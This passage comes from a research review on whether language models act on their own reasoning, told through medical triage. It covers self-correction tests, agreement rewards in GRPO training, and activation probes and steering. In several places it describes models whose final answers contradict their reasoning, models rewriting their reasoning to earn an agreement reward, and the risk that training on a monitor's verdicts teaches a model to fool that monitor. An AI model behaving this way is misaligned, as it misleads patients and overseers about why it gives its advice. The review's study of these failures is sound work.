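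Five models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87% overall, when it judged each step separately with a yes or no. When the models reasoned about every step before judging it, they wrongly reported mistakes in many more of the correct traces. The researchers' explanation is that each additional judgment is another chance of a false alarm. For example, a checker that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps (a hypothetical figure) will object at least once in 46% of correct twelve-step traces.

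For the repair test, the researchers took the location of the mistake from the labels. They cut the trace off just before the faulty step, had PaLM 2 write a different step, and let it continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting at a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location accounted for much of the improvement.

The repair also spoiled some answers that had been right despite a faulty step, up to 11% of them depending on the task. Most tasks had only 45 such answers, so these rates are rough. On the shuffled-objects task, *f* was 43.9% and *b* was 6.7%, so the repair raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues give the example of a model that starts at 99% and ends at 92.8%.

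They also simulated detectors of varying quality. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once the detector found the right location about 60% to 70% of the time. They then trained a small classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth. It did better than a prompted PaLM 2, a much larger model, on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 38%.

This favours using a separate check to find mistakes and the model to repair them. If the model can often repair a mistake but seldom finds it, better detection is more useful than another request to review, and the detector need not be a language model. A comparison rule could send the chatbot a specific message saying that the explanation names ketoacidosis but the letter is C, and that the two conflict. Such a message is much closer to Tyen's repair test than "please check your answer" is.

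In triage, a hospital would have to check the repaired answer again, because most repairs failed even when the model was told exactly where the error was, and the chatbot could also remove the conflict by deleting the word "ketoacidosis". Where a safe default exists, as in triage, escalating the case may be simpler than asking for a repair.

### Reasoning models

All of these experiments predate reasoning models, whose developers train them to write long traces in which they often question and redo earlier steps. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether older failures came from a lack of knowledge or from a failure to use it. Tsui put the same mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and counted how often the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is

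1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

A model's self-correction blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake appears in its own text instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of the same mistakes in its own text has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they recovered from their own mistakes more often than from the user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% in the non-reasoning models. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of its mistakes without the word and 79.3% with it. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%.

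So some of the older models could have corrected themselves but did not start. How much this helps in practice is less clear, because Tsui planted the mistakes. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of errors from their own output when those errors were presented as a user's. A hospital would face errors of this kind if it tried to catch bad advice by pasting it into a new conversation with the same model. The benchmark also contains only flawed answers, so it does not test whether "Wait" spoils right answers, and *b* is not measured.

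*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after they first arrived at an answer. Most of the later reflection confirmed that answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. The low correction rate is compatible with Tsui's result if reasoning models catch slips on the way to an answer but rarely change the answer once they have it. A low rate is also partly to be expected when the first answer is usually right.

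Review seems to help a little on open-ended work. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to produce test items that met stated constraints, such as not copying existing items, then had them reflect on their failures and try again. Pass rates rose for every model, but 85% of the 567 new attempts failed in the same way as the original. In one example, o4-mini mentioned the ban on copying in its reasoning while choosing an existing item, much like a model that names ketoacidosis but advises the patient to wait. Pass rates rose by 0.036 for reasoning models and 0.111 for the others, but with only 40 and 24 sessions respectively, the difference could be due to chance.

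Better models may also make errors that are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged their own and one another's answers on maths, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. When checking maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make visible errors, including self-contradictions, while strong ones more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o had only a small advantage as a checker over a 7-billion-parameter model.

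This is mixed news for a rule that compares reasoning with recommendation. Contradictions are among the easier errors to catch, but they probably make up a shrinking share of the errors that remain. (A checker may also share the model's mistakes, which matters when choosing one.)

The 2023 warning about answer keys still holds because it rests on arithmetic. The finding that models are poor at locating their own mistakes holds more narrowly, since reasoning models recover well from planted mistakes but seldom overturn an answer they have reached themselves. Of the three claims, later studies give the least support to the claim that review makes answers worse. However, none of these studies repeats Huang's before-and-after test on the models of 2026, and reflection inside a single trace differs from prompting the model again to doubt its answer, so the present value of *b* is unknown. Training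 models to correct themselves is also different from prompting them to do so.

### Checking only for agreement

A model could be asked whether its advice follows from its explanation, which should be easier than judging whether the advice is right. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the correct answers that checkers wrongly rejected involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. Checking whether the advice agrees with the explanation requires neither a solution nor the patient's message. A developer could therefore withhold the message, so that a friend's reassurance in it could influence the check only through the explanation.

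The checker still needs the same medical premises as a fixed rule, and equivocal explanations like the asthma ones would remain hard to judge.

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test, though it is an old one. The test used short puzzles about who a pronoun refers to. In one, a guard admires a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model reasoned that the guard enjoyed the writer's novels, but answered that "he" was the guard. GPT-4 had to detect such contradictions in the output of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. It scored 52.2% on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that were correct. Four computer science students averaged 66.7%.

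These scores are weak evidence about checks for agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer. First, the definition of self-contradiction includes right answers that rest on bad reasoning. In the set behind the 52.2% figure, about two-thirds of the cases were circular arguments, which assume the answer and therefore agree with it. Second, the method that achieved the score combined GPT-4's verdict on the reasoning with whether the answer was correct, which requires an answer key that a program checking live advice would not have.

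Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not need the key. They removed the conclusion from the reasoning, asked for an answer based on what was left, and flagged any change. This scored only 20.8% on the GPT-3.5 output. On Mistral's answers to the same puzzles, which much more often followed sound reasoning with a wrong answer, it scored 58.4%, slightly above the elaborate method's 54.3%. Hiding the letter and asking which one follows may therefore be a reasonable check for the failure in the ketoacidosis answers.

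Newer models are much better at detecting plain contradictions, at least in the text they are given. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of the sets, DeepSeek R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. But the contradictions were in the question, not between a model's reasoning and its answer, and the test included no consistent sets, so it could not measure false alarms.

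There appears to be no good published test of whether current models can detect when their own recommendation contradicts their reasoning. Such a test would need real answers, some consistent and some not, labeled by people who ignored whether the advice was right. It would also have to count both false alarms and missed contradictions.

### Confidence as a self-check

Instead of asking the model to review its answer, a developer might ask how sure it is and escalate the answers it doubts. The clearest recent evidence against this is the psychiatric test already mentioned, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. It used 112 written cases, each described in full in one message, and the chatbots returned a letter, a rationale and a confidence rating. In 23 of the 415 answers to emergency cases (5.5%), the chatbot under-triaged the patient by choosing care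 within 24 to 48 hours, and it reported high confidence in all 23.

The confidence ratings carried very little information, because only about 73 of the 1,665 were anything other than high. At that rate, 23 errors picked at random would all have had high ratings about a third of the time, so the high ratings on the errors don't show that the chatbots were especially confident when they were wrong. The chatbots chose the wrong letter 786 times, mostly by being too cautious. Even if every lower rating had been on a wrong answer, escalating those cases would have caught fewer than one error in ten.

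Asking the same question again and taking a majority vote would probably not have helped much either, because voting can remove random errors but not an error the chatbot makes every time. When the researchers sent identical messages to the chatbots three times, the letters were very stable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.971 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

The rationales for the 23 errors resemble the asthma explanations from ChatGPT Health. The chatbots often identified severe deterioration or an inability to stay safe, then justified the less urgent letter by noting no active suicidal intent or current violence. A model asked whether such a rationale supports the letter could reasonably answer yes.

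## Experiments that train models to act on their reasoning

A developer who can retrain a model can reward it for acting on its reasoning, rather than relying on asking it to review its answers. The most direct measurement of how often a model fails to act on its reasoning comes from a simple game in which a program can score both the reasoning and the action.

### Right reasoning, wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models a bandit task. The model chooses among coloured buttons, trying to collect as much reward as it can in 50 presses. Each button gives random rewards around a fixed average, which the model isn't told. Pressing the best button so far is the safe choice, but a new one might give more.

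A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) balances the two. It presses any untried buttons first. After that, it presses the button with the highest score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press of that button. In one of the paper's examples, the green button has averaged 0.54 over four presses and gets a bonus of 0.50, for a score of 1.04. The red button has averaged 1.13 over three presses and gets a bonus of 0.58, for a score of 1.71, so UCB presses red.

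The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the correct button the highest score, as it did in 87% of the rationales. Yet the model pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons already tried, 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). The paper is unclear about whether these are shares of all presses or only of those with correct reasoning. Either way, the model followed its correct reasoning about a quarter of the time or less.

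Most of the failures to act on the reasoning are of one narrow kind, in which the model doesn't press an untried button when it is due. By the paper's definitions, this is the only case where the greedy choice differs from the UCB choice. A few lines of code that read the written scores and pressed the button with the highest one would have removed the gap. That works because this reasoning ends in numbers and everyone agrees what to do with them, which is not true of a paragraph about asthma.

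Schmied's team then trained the smaller 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, which made reasoning and button presses that earned more reward more likely. Both models came closer to the best possible reward, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Giving it an extra point for each new button raised that share from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model and trained the other two.

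Better play also doesn't prove that a model has begun to act on its reasoning. A model trained to copy UCB's presses did about as well as UCB whether or not its training examples included reasoning.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier trained models to revise their answers, using a method called SCoRe that they described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A model rewarded for two attempts tends to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so SCoRe trains in two stages. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model has to learn to change its answers. The second rewards both attempts, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

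On a set of competition maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy originally fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After SCoRe training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the change from losing 11.2 points to gaining 4.4. SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The share of right answers that revision spoiled (*b* in the previous section) fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers that it fixed (*f*) rose only from about 10% to 15%.

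Later work has largely turned to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *In-Token Rationality Optimization* as one of the two main approaches in recent research. The model writes one long reasoning trace, including any self-correction, and a program checks the final answer. This usually gives better answers, but the reward doesn't require the answer to follow from the trace.

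### When only the final answer earns a reward

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* has the best before-and-after evidence, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. On maths questions with images, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4% after training, while agreement between reasoning and answer fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. On questions about expert-level videos, agreement fell from 82.3% to 79.7% and accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.8%. Human raters also found less agreement after training, but they read only 50 answers per test, so the difference was two or three answers.

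A second test in the same paper gave the opposite result. The researchers kept the reasoning, shuffled the answer options and asked again. GRPO raised the share of video questions on which the model chose the same option both times from 31.4% to 49.8%. Before GRPO, many traces ended with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", but after the shuffle, C was a different option. A model that copied the letter therefore failed the test by following its reasoning too literally. So whether final-answer rewards lower agreement depends partly on how one measures it.

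In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label about 719,000 answers from the early, middle and late stages of training. Mismatches between reasoning and answers persisted throughout and often became more common. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning and answers agreed only 57.9% of the time after GRPO. They give no figure for the model before training, so this is evidence that agreement was low, but not that it fell. Accuracy can rise while agreement falls, at least in small models that read images or video. The measured falls in agreement are a few points, and they don't always come with better answers.

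Studies disagree about whether the reasoning or the final answer is more often right when the two conflict. On the expert-level videos, one GRPO-trained model gave a wrong answer after right reasoning 18.4% of the time and a right answer after wrong reasoning 2.5% of the time. Cao and colleagues found that the final answer was right more often than the answer implied by the reasoning. A program that replaced every mismatched answer with the reasoning's conclusion would raise accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second. That is a good reason to escalate a mismatch to a person instead of resolving it automatically.

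### Adding a reward for agreement

To discourage mismatches, researchers add a second reward to GRPO. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a point if it matches the answer key.
3. Another scorer judges whether the reasoning supports the answer, and the program adds that score multiplied by a chosen weight λ. The total reward is *R* = correctness + λ × agreement.
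4. The program compares each total with the rest of the group. An answer's advantage is *A* = (*R* − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
5. Training makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in answers with a negative one less probable.

The last step treats the reasoning and the final answer alike, so if the two disagree, the reward doesn't indicate which one to change.

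The studies differ mainly in the third step. Cao's team trained a small classifier on GPT-5's labels. On held-out maths answers it recognised 76% of the mismatches and 86% of the matches, so the reward is often wrong. The option-shuffling method gives 1 point if the model is right both times, 0.9 if it is right once, and 0.3 if it gives the same wrong answer twice. Chen's team keeps a second copy of the model that changes slowly during training, and measures the probability this copy assigns to the answer when given the question and the reasoning. An answer can earn the bonus only if it is right and that probability is close to or above the average for the right answers in the group.

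All three methods raised agreement for 7-billion-parameter models. Option shuffling brought agreement to 87.5% on the maths questions and 82.8% on the expert-level videos, with accuracy of 71.5% and 65.6%. Chen and colleagues trained on videos of people in kitchens, asking what the person would do next. Agreement rose from 57.9% to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest test, which used unfamiliar places and tasks, rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But they also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Removing the penalty without adding the bonus gave 70.0% agreement and 51.3% accuracy, so the bonus accounts for about half of the gain in agreement and a third of the gain in accuracy.

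Pushing harder for agreement tends to lower accuracy. When Cao's team added the two rewards together instead of normalising them separately, mismatches fell to about 1% or less on three of the five tests. But accuracy was lower on all five tests than with separate normalisation, and on three it was lower than with no agreement reward. In a variant tested by Chen's team, the second copy answered from the reasoning, and the model earned a bonus if that answer was right. Agreement reached 86.4%, the highest in their study, but accuracy on the hardest test was four points lower than with their main method.

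### Two ways to agree

The diabetes case from the opening section shows how a model can earn an agreement reward without giving better advice. Suppose the model writes four answers for the patient with ketoacidosis, for whom the correct option is D. The table shows the advantage of each answer under three rewards. Correctness is worth one point, agreement is worth one point, and the bonus in the last column is worth half a point.

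| Reasoning and letter | Agreement only | Agreement plus correctness | Correctness, with a bonus for agreement only if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names ketoacidosis, D | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Names ketoacidosis, C | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Describes a mild upset, C | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Describes a mild upset, D | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |

In the second answer, the reasoning supports D but the model chooses C. The model can remove this contradiction by changing the letter to D, which gives the first answer, or by rewriting the reasoning to fit C, which gives the third. If agreement is the only thing rewarded, training favours both equally. With an added point for correctness, the first answer scores higher than the third, but the third still scores higher than the second. Under the last reward, which follows the *GRPO-CARE* design, the model gains nothing by rewriting the reasoning. The two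 rewards that distinguish the first answer from the third both require someone to have told the program that D is right.

Agreement rates and accuracy, reported separately, don't show which route a model took. Cao and colleagues give more detail by sorting answers by both whether they agree with the reasoning and whether they are correct. The table shows the percentage of answers in each category for one 7-billion-parameter model, comparing ordinary GRPO with their method.

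| | Maths with images, GRPO | Maths with images, CORA | Visual puzzles, GRPO | Visual puzzles, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and right | 9.08 | 15.46 | 62.55 | 73.55 |
| Agrees and wrong | 30.20 | 53.75 | 20.95 | 22.65 |
| Disagrees and right | 1.48 | 1.02 | 12.90 | 2.85 |
| Disagrees and wrong | 59.24 | 29.77 | 3.60 | 0.95 |

On the maths questions, the share of consistent wrong answers grew nearly four times as much as the share of consistent right ones. On the puzzles, overall accuracy rose by only about one point, so most of the new agreement seems to have come from reasoning that now matched answers the model was already getting right. This doesn't harm the answers, but the reasoning may be no more faithful than before. Zhu's method deliberately fits reasoning to an answer by favouring words the model would rate as more probable if it had already been given the answer key. The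 method raised maths accuracy and is safe as long as the key is right.

The maths figures need some caution because the paper's main results put the GRPO model's mismatch rate at 15.80%, while this breakdown implies 60.72%. The breakdown may count answers with no clear conclusion as mismatches. If so, part of the increase in consistent wrong answers comes from answers that previously reached no clear conclusion. The counts also show only net changes, not how individual answers changed.

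However, training for agreement makes a comparison rule less useful, because it leaves fewer contradictions to detect. With GRPO alone, a perfect comparison rule would catch 66% of the wrong maths answers and 15% of the wrong puzzle answers. After agreement training, it would catch 36% and 4%. Puzzle errors were nearly as common as before, but almost all of them now agreed with their reasoning. An input rule would remain as useful as before because it ignores the reasoning.

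### Catching an answer that comes before its reasoning

Another way to separate the two routes is to find when the model settles on its answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cuts a reasoning trace at eleven points from start to finish and asks the model to answer immediately at each one. If the answers converge gradually on the final one, the reasoning probably contributed, but if they match it from the beginning, the rest of the trace probably didn't determine it.

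The researchers used o3-mini to look for flaws in traces from two 32-billion-parameter models. On questions about everyday knowledge, traces with early commitment had 2.8 times as many flaws as the others. On graduate-level science and multi-step puzzles, the ratio was only 1.1. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. For example, one question asked what a man would dislike, and the model wrote that he would probably favour option D, then chose A. At every point where the researchers cut this trace, more than 90% of the model's answers were A.

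To train against this, they record how often the model's answer is right at six points in the trace, multiply those six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and subtract the sum from the answer's advantage. If the answer is right at every point, the sum is zero. If the share of right answers climbs evenly from 0% to 100%, the sum is −0.7, so the advantage rises by 0.7. In effect, the method rewards reasoning that leads the model to the right answer and gives no extra reward when the model already had that answer before reasoning.

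On a hard arithmetic game, in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary GRPO to 61.1% with the method. The share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. It also fell among right answers alone, from 23.5% to 9.2%, so the drop isn't just due to fewer wrong answers. On an easier version, accuracy rose by only about two points. Part of the 42-point gain on the hard game came from partial credit for wrong answers that were right at some earlier point. When the method was applied only to right answers, the gain was 24 points.

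The training needs an answer key, but the measurement doesn't, because researchers can compare the model's early answers with its own final one. A hospital running an open-weight model could truncate its triage traces the same way to see whether the model had settled on a letter before discussing the blood results. But early commitment isn't always a fault. A model that settles on D as soon as it reads a textbook description of a stroke is doing what a good triage nurse would do, and rewarding gradual confidence could teach it to express false doubt.

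### Advice without an answer key

Every gain in these experiments depended on a program that could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The bandit gave a reward after each press, and the maths and video questions had answer keys. Some gains carried over to new kinds of questions, but these also had checkable answers. The option-shuffling method, trained only on videos, beat GRPO by 1.5 and 1.2 points on two sets of maths questions, and Chen's model improved on questions about hobbies and work after training on questions about kitchens.

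Triage falls somewhere in between. A developer could use the letters physicians chose as the answer key, as the Mount Sinai team did, and apply any of these rewards, but the model would also learn the physicians' mistakes. If D is the wrong label for the asthma patient who reports only symptoms, as the physician in the Macquarie study thought, a combined reward would teach the model to write more alarming explanations to support that label. Most health questions also don't have four lettered options. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) notes that methods which alter the question and look for a stable answer are best suited to closed-answer settings. Advice to check your ketones and go to hospital if they are high has no answer options to shuffle.

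Scoring would also be harder in triage than in maths, where the scorer mostly has to check whether the number at the end of the trace matches the number in the answer. A triage scorer would need the same medical premises as a fixed rule. Even in maths, Cao's classifier missed about a quarter of the mismatches. If a scorer systematically misread some kinds of medical explanation, training would reward the model for writing them. This risk grows when developers use any monitor's verdict on reasoning as a training signal.

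It is also unclear whether these results hold for larger models. Apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash in the SCoRe experiment, the models trained in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters, and the effect of size was mixed. Cao's smallest model became less accurate and less consistent on maths with images, while the larger ones improved on both. Gai's team found that larger models committed to their answers earlier even before reinforcement learning. The studies give reasonable evidence that training can reduce contradictions where answers are checkable, but very little evidence about whether it would make a large commercial model's medical advice safer, and none of them trained a model on triage. The agreement rewards raised accuracy, but reasoning and answer still conflicted in 12.5% of the maths answers under option shuffling and 17.6% of the video answers under Chen's main method.

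## Experiments that alter a model's internal activations

Researchers who can run a model themselves can edit its activations while it answers, instead of retraining it. To justify this repair, they have to show that the model holds the right information internally and that editing the activations improves its advice.

### Reading activations and editing them

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each layer produces a list of 3,584 numbers for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads such a list. Researchers train it on activations from labelled cases, and it learns one weight for each number:

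P(hazard) = σ(w · h + b).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A probe does not change the model.

Researchers use a *steering vector* to change the model's behaviour. The vector is the model's average activations on cases it got right minus its average activations on cases it got wrong. Researchers add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it writes a new answer.

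A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, such as medical symptoms. A researcher can raise or lower a feature's value and convert the result back into an activation. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named concepts built into the model itself. The model's computation passes through this layer, and a person can overwrite the concepts' values.

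### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried all of these tools on 400 triage cases. A physician wrote 200, and the rest were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 cases as hazards, a broad label that covered anaphylaxis and overdoses but also prescription adherence and privacy concerns.

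The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and 40 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe on its activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

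The team then tried to correct the hazards that Qwen had missed. For concept steering, they needed a different model, Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 named medical concepts. They counted its corrections only on the physician-written cases. The table shows the main results and the controls, in which the team made a random edit of the same kind.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards broken |
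|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Control: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Control: random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
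| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Control: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Control: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The concept-steering result is weak evidence about whether a model can be made to use information it already has, because Steerling showed little sign of having that information. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases. The best of the main concept edits also switched the hazard concepts off, and switching off random concepts corrected more misses. If an edit only disrupted Steerling enough to make it answer again, flagging 36% of the physician-written hazards at random, the edit would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 correct detections. The random edit's results were close to this.

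The autoencoder result is odd in another way, because the edit had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change at layer 14. But they trained the autoencoder from scratch on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was also not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at once. Even random directions flipped 14 answers at strength 1, so a working edit would probably flip a few by accident. The paper reports no test of the autoencoder edit on a behaviour that steering is known to change, so it is hard to tell whether later layers compensated or the edit was too weak.

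Activation patching and the steering vector are almost the same method here. Both subtract the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and add the result at the last token of the prompt, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The study therefore tested about three distinct ideas, and the similar results from these two methods do not independently confirm each other.

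The strongest steering vector produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards, which would raise detection from 65 to 80 of 144. This figure is probably optimistic, since the team appears to have tested the vector on the same cases used to build it. The random control at strength 10 did not finish within the computing budget. More importantly for triage, the results don't include how many benign cases the steered model newly flagged. A vector that simply made Qwen recommend a doctor more often would correct many misses and lose few correct detections, but it would increase over-triage.

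The "corrected" count can also include answers that are still wrong. An answer that told a patient with anaphylaxis to call a doctor would count as a detected hazard, although the patient needs an ambulance. ChatGPT Health made a similar error with ketoacidosis. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which studies edits to models that use software tools, has a better scheme. It counts separately the errors that change to the required action, the errors that change to a different wrong action, and the right answers that become wrong.

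### How much the model knew

Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC and report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. The subtraction isn't valid, because the detection rate (sensitivity) is the share of hazards flagged at one cut-off, while AUROC measures how well scores rank hazards above benign cases across all cut-offs. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the paper gives enough data to calculate it for both. The probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly and Qwen's answers were correct for 70%, a gap of about 26 points.

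Some of that gap comes from the program that read the answers. Qwen often gave its advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's provider, and the program missed it. With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, or 105 of 144 hazards. So Qwen may have caught around 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed, and the steering vector may partly have captured a difference in phrasing. Using the same program to read the steered answers makes the counts comparable, as the team argues, but a change in the counts could still reflect different wording rather than different advice.

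The probe also had an advantage over Qwen because it learned from physicians' labels what counted as a hazard, whereas Qwen had only the prompt's wording, "any clinical hazard requiring action". At least 21 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, and a reader could reasonably take that wording to exclude them.

The probe could also have learned to recognise where a case came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The team reports no control for this.

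The published figures show that the probe did more than recognise the source of each case. An AUROC of 0.982 means that it ranked about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case in the wrong order. Even if all 660 were among the 8,976 pairs in which both cases were physician-written, the AUROC for those pairs would be about 0.93. For the real messages, which are the ones that matter for deployment, the same calculation allows an AUROC as low as 0.71, and there are only 12 hazards to estimate it from.

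A high score doesn't show that Qwen had recognized the danger either. The probe used activations averaged over all the input tokens, and it already scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. It may therefore have relied largely on which words the message contained. A trained classifier can pick out dangerous messages from a model's activations even if the model itself hasn't recognized that they are dangerous.

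A model can rank cases well by urgency and still miss many emergencies if it recommends hospital only when it is nearly certain. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage recommendation. It then measures whether the recommendations change when the prompt specifies how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary hospital referral. If the model misses emergencies because its threshold for recommending hospital is too high, adding this information to the prompt could be a simpler fix than editing activations.

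Written reasoning contradicts the final decision much less often than a 53-point gap would suggest, at least in one test of stronger models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that on cancer care questions, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, committed to actions more readily, and often to wrong ones.

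### Where urgency fades in a multiple-choice prompt

Fraile Navarro, who led the replication of the Mount Sinai test, also looked for where inside a model the answer format makes a difference. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave 60 cases in patients' wording to three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They used two versions of each prompt, which differed only in that one added instructions to choose a letter from A to D.

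The researchers used sparse autoencoders that other groups had trained, and picked three features per layer that were active on medical text and mostly inactive on other topics. These features peaked in the patient's description in at least 98% of instances, with or without the letter instructions. They were inactive at the decision token, the last token before the model picks its letter, in all 60 cases in every model. In the two Gemma models, features that peak on the answer key and its instructions accounted for over 90% of the measured direct influence on the letters.

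Medical features detect a topic rather than urgency, so the team also trained probes to recognise cases where the emergency department was an accepted answer. The table gives the probes' AUROC in the letter format and the models' accuracy in both formats.

| Model | Urgency probe on case text | Urgency probe at decision token | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 55.0% | 71.7% |
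| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 75.0% | 68.3% |

Answering in free text instead of choosing a letter made the smallest model, with 4B parameters, more accurate and the other two less accurate, though Qwen's difference could be chance. The 4B model's gain depended on which letter stood for which advice. In all 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it chose B (see a doctor within weeks) in the letter format when the right answer was C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). When the researchers reassigned the letters in every possible order, its accuracy in the letter format rose to 69.8%, almost the same as in free text.

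In Qwen3-8B, the probe found no trace of urgency at the decision token, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases. The information must have reached the answer by a route the probe didn't detect, perhaps in a later layer, since the team examined only one layer in that model. The probe results therefore don't establish that the model reads the danger correctly and then loses it before answering. Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't claim that the features they found cause the answers. When they removed the features most closely tied to the format in the 4B model, or steered against the format direction, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. But the removal altered the activations by only about 0.4% on average, which they concede was too little to change the model's choice.

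These prompts also asked for only a letter. In the Mount Sinai template, the model wrote an explanation first, so the word "ketoacidosis" appeared in the text immediately before the letter. No experiment has yet traced what happens to the urgency signal when the explanation comes first.

### Later attempts at steering

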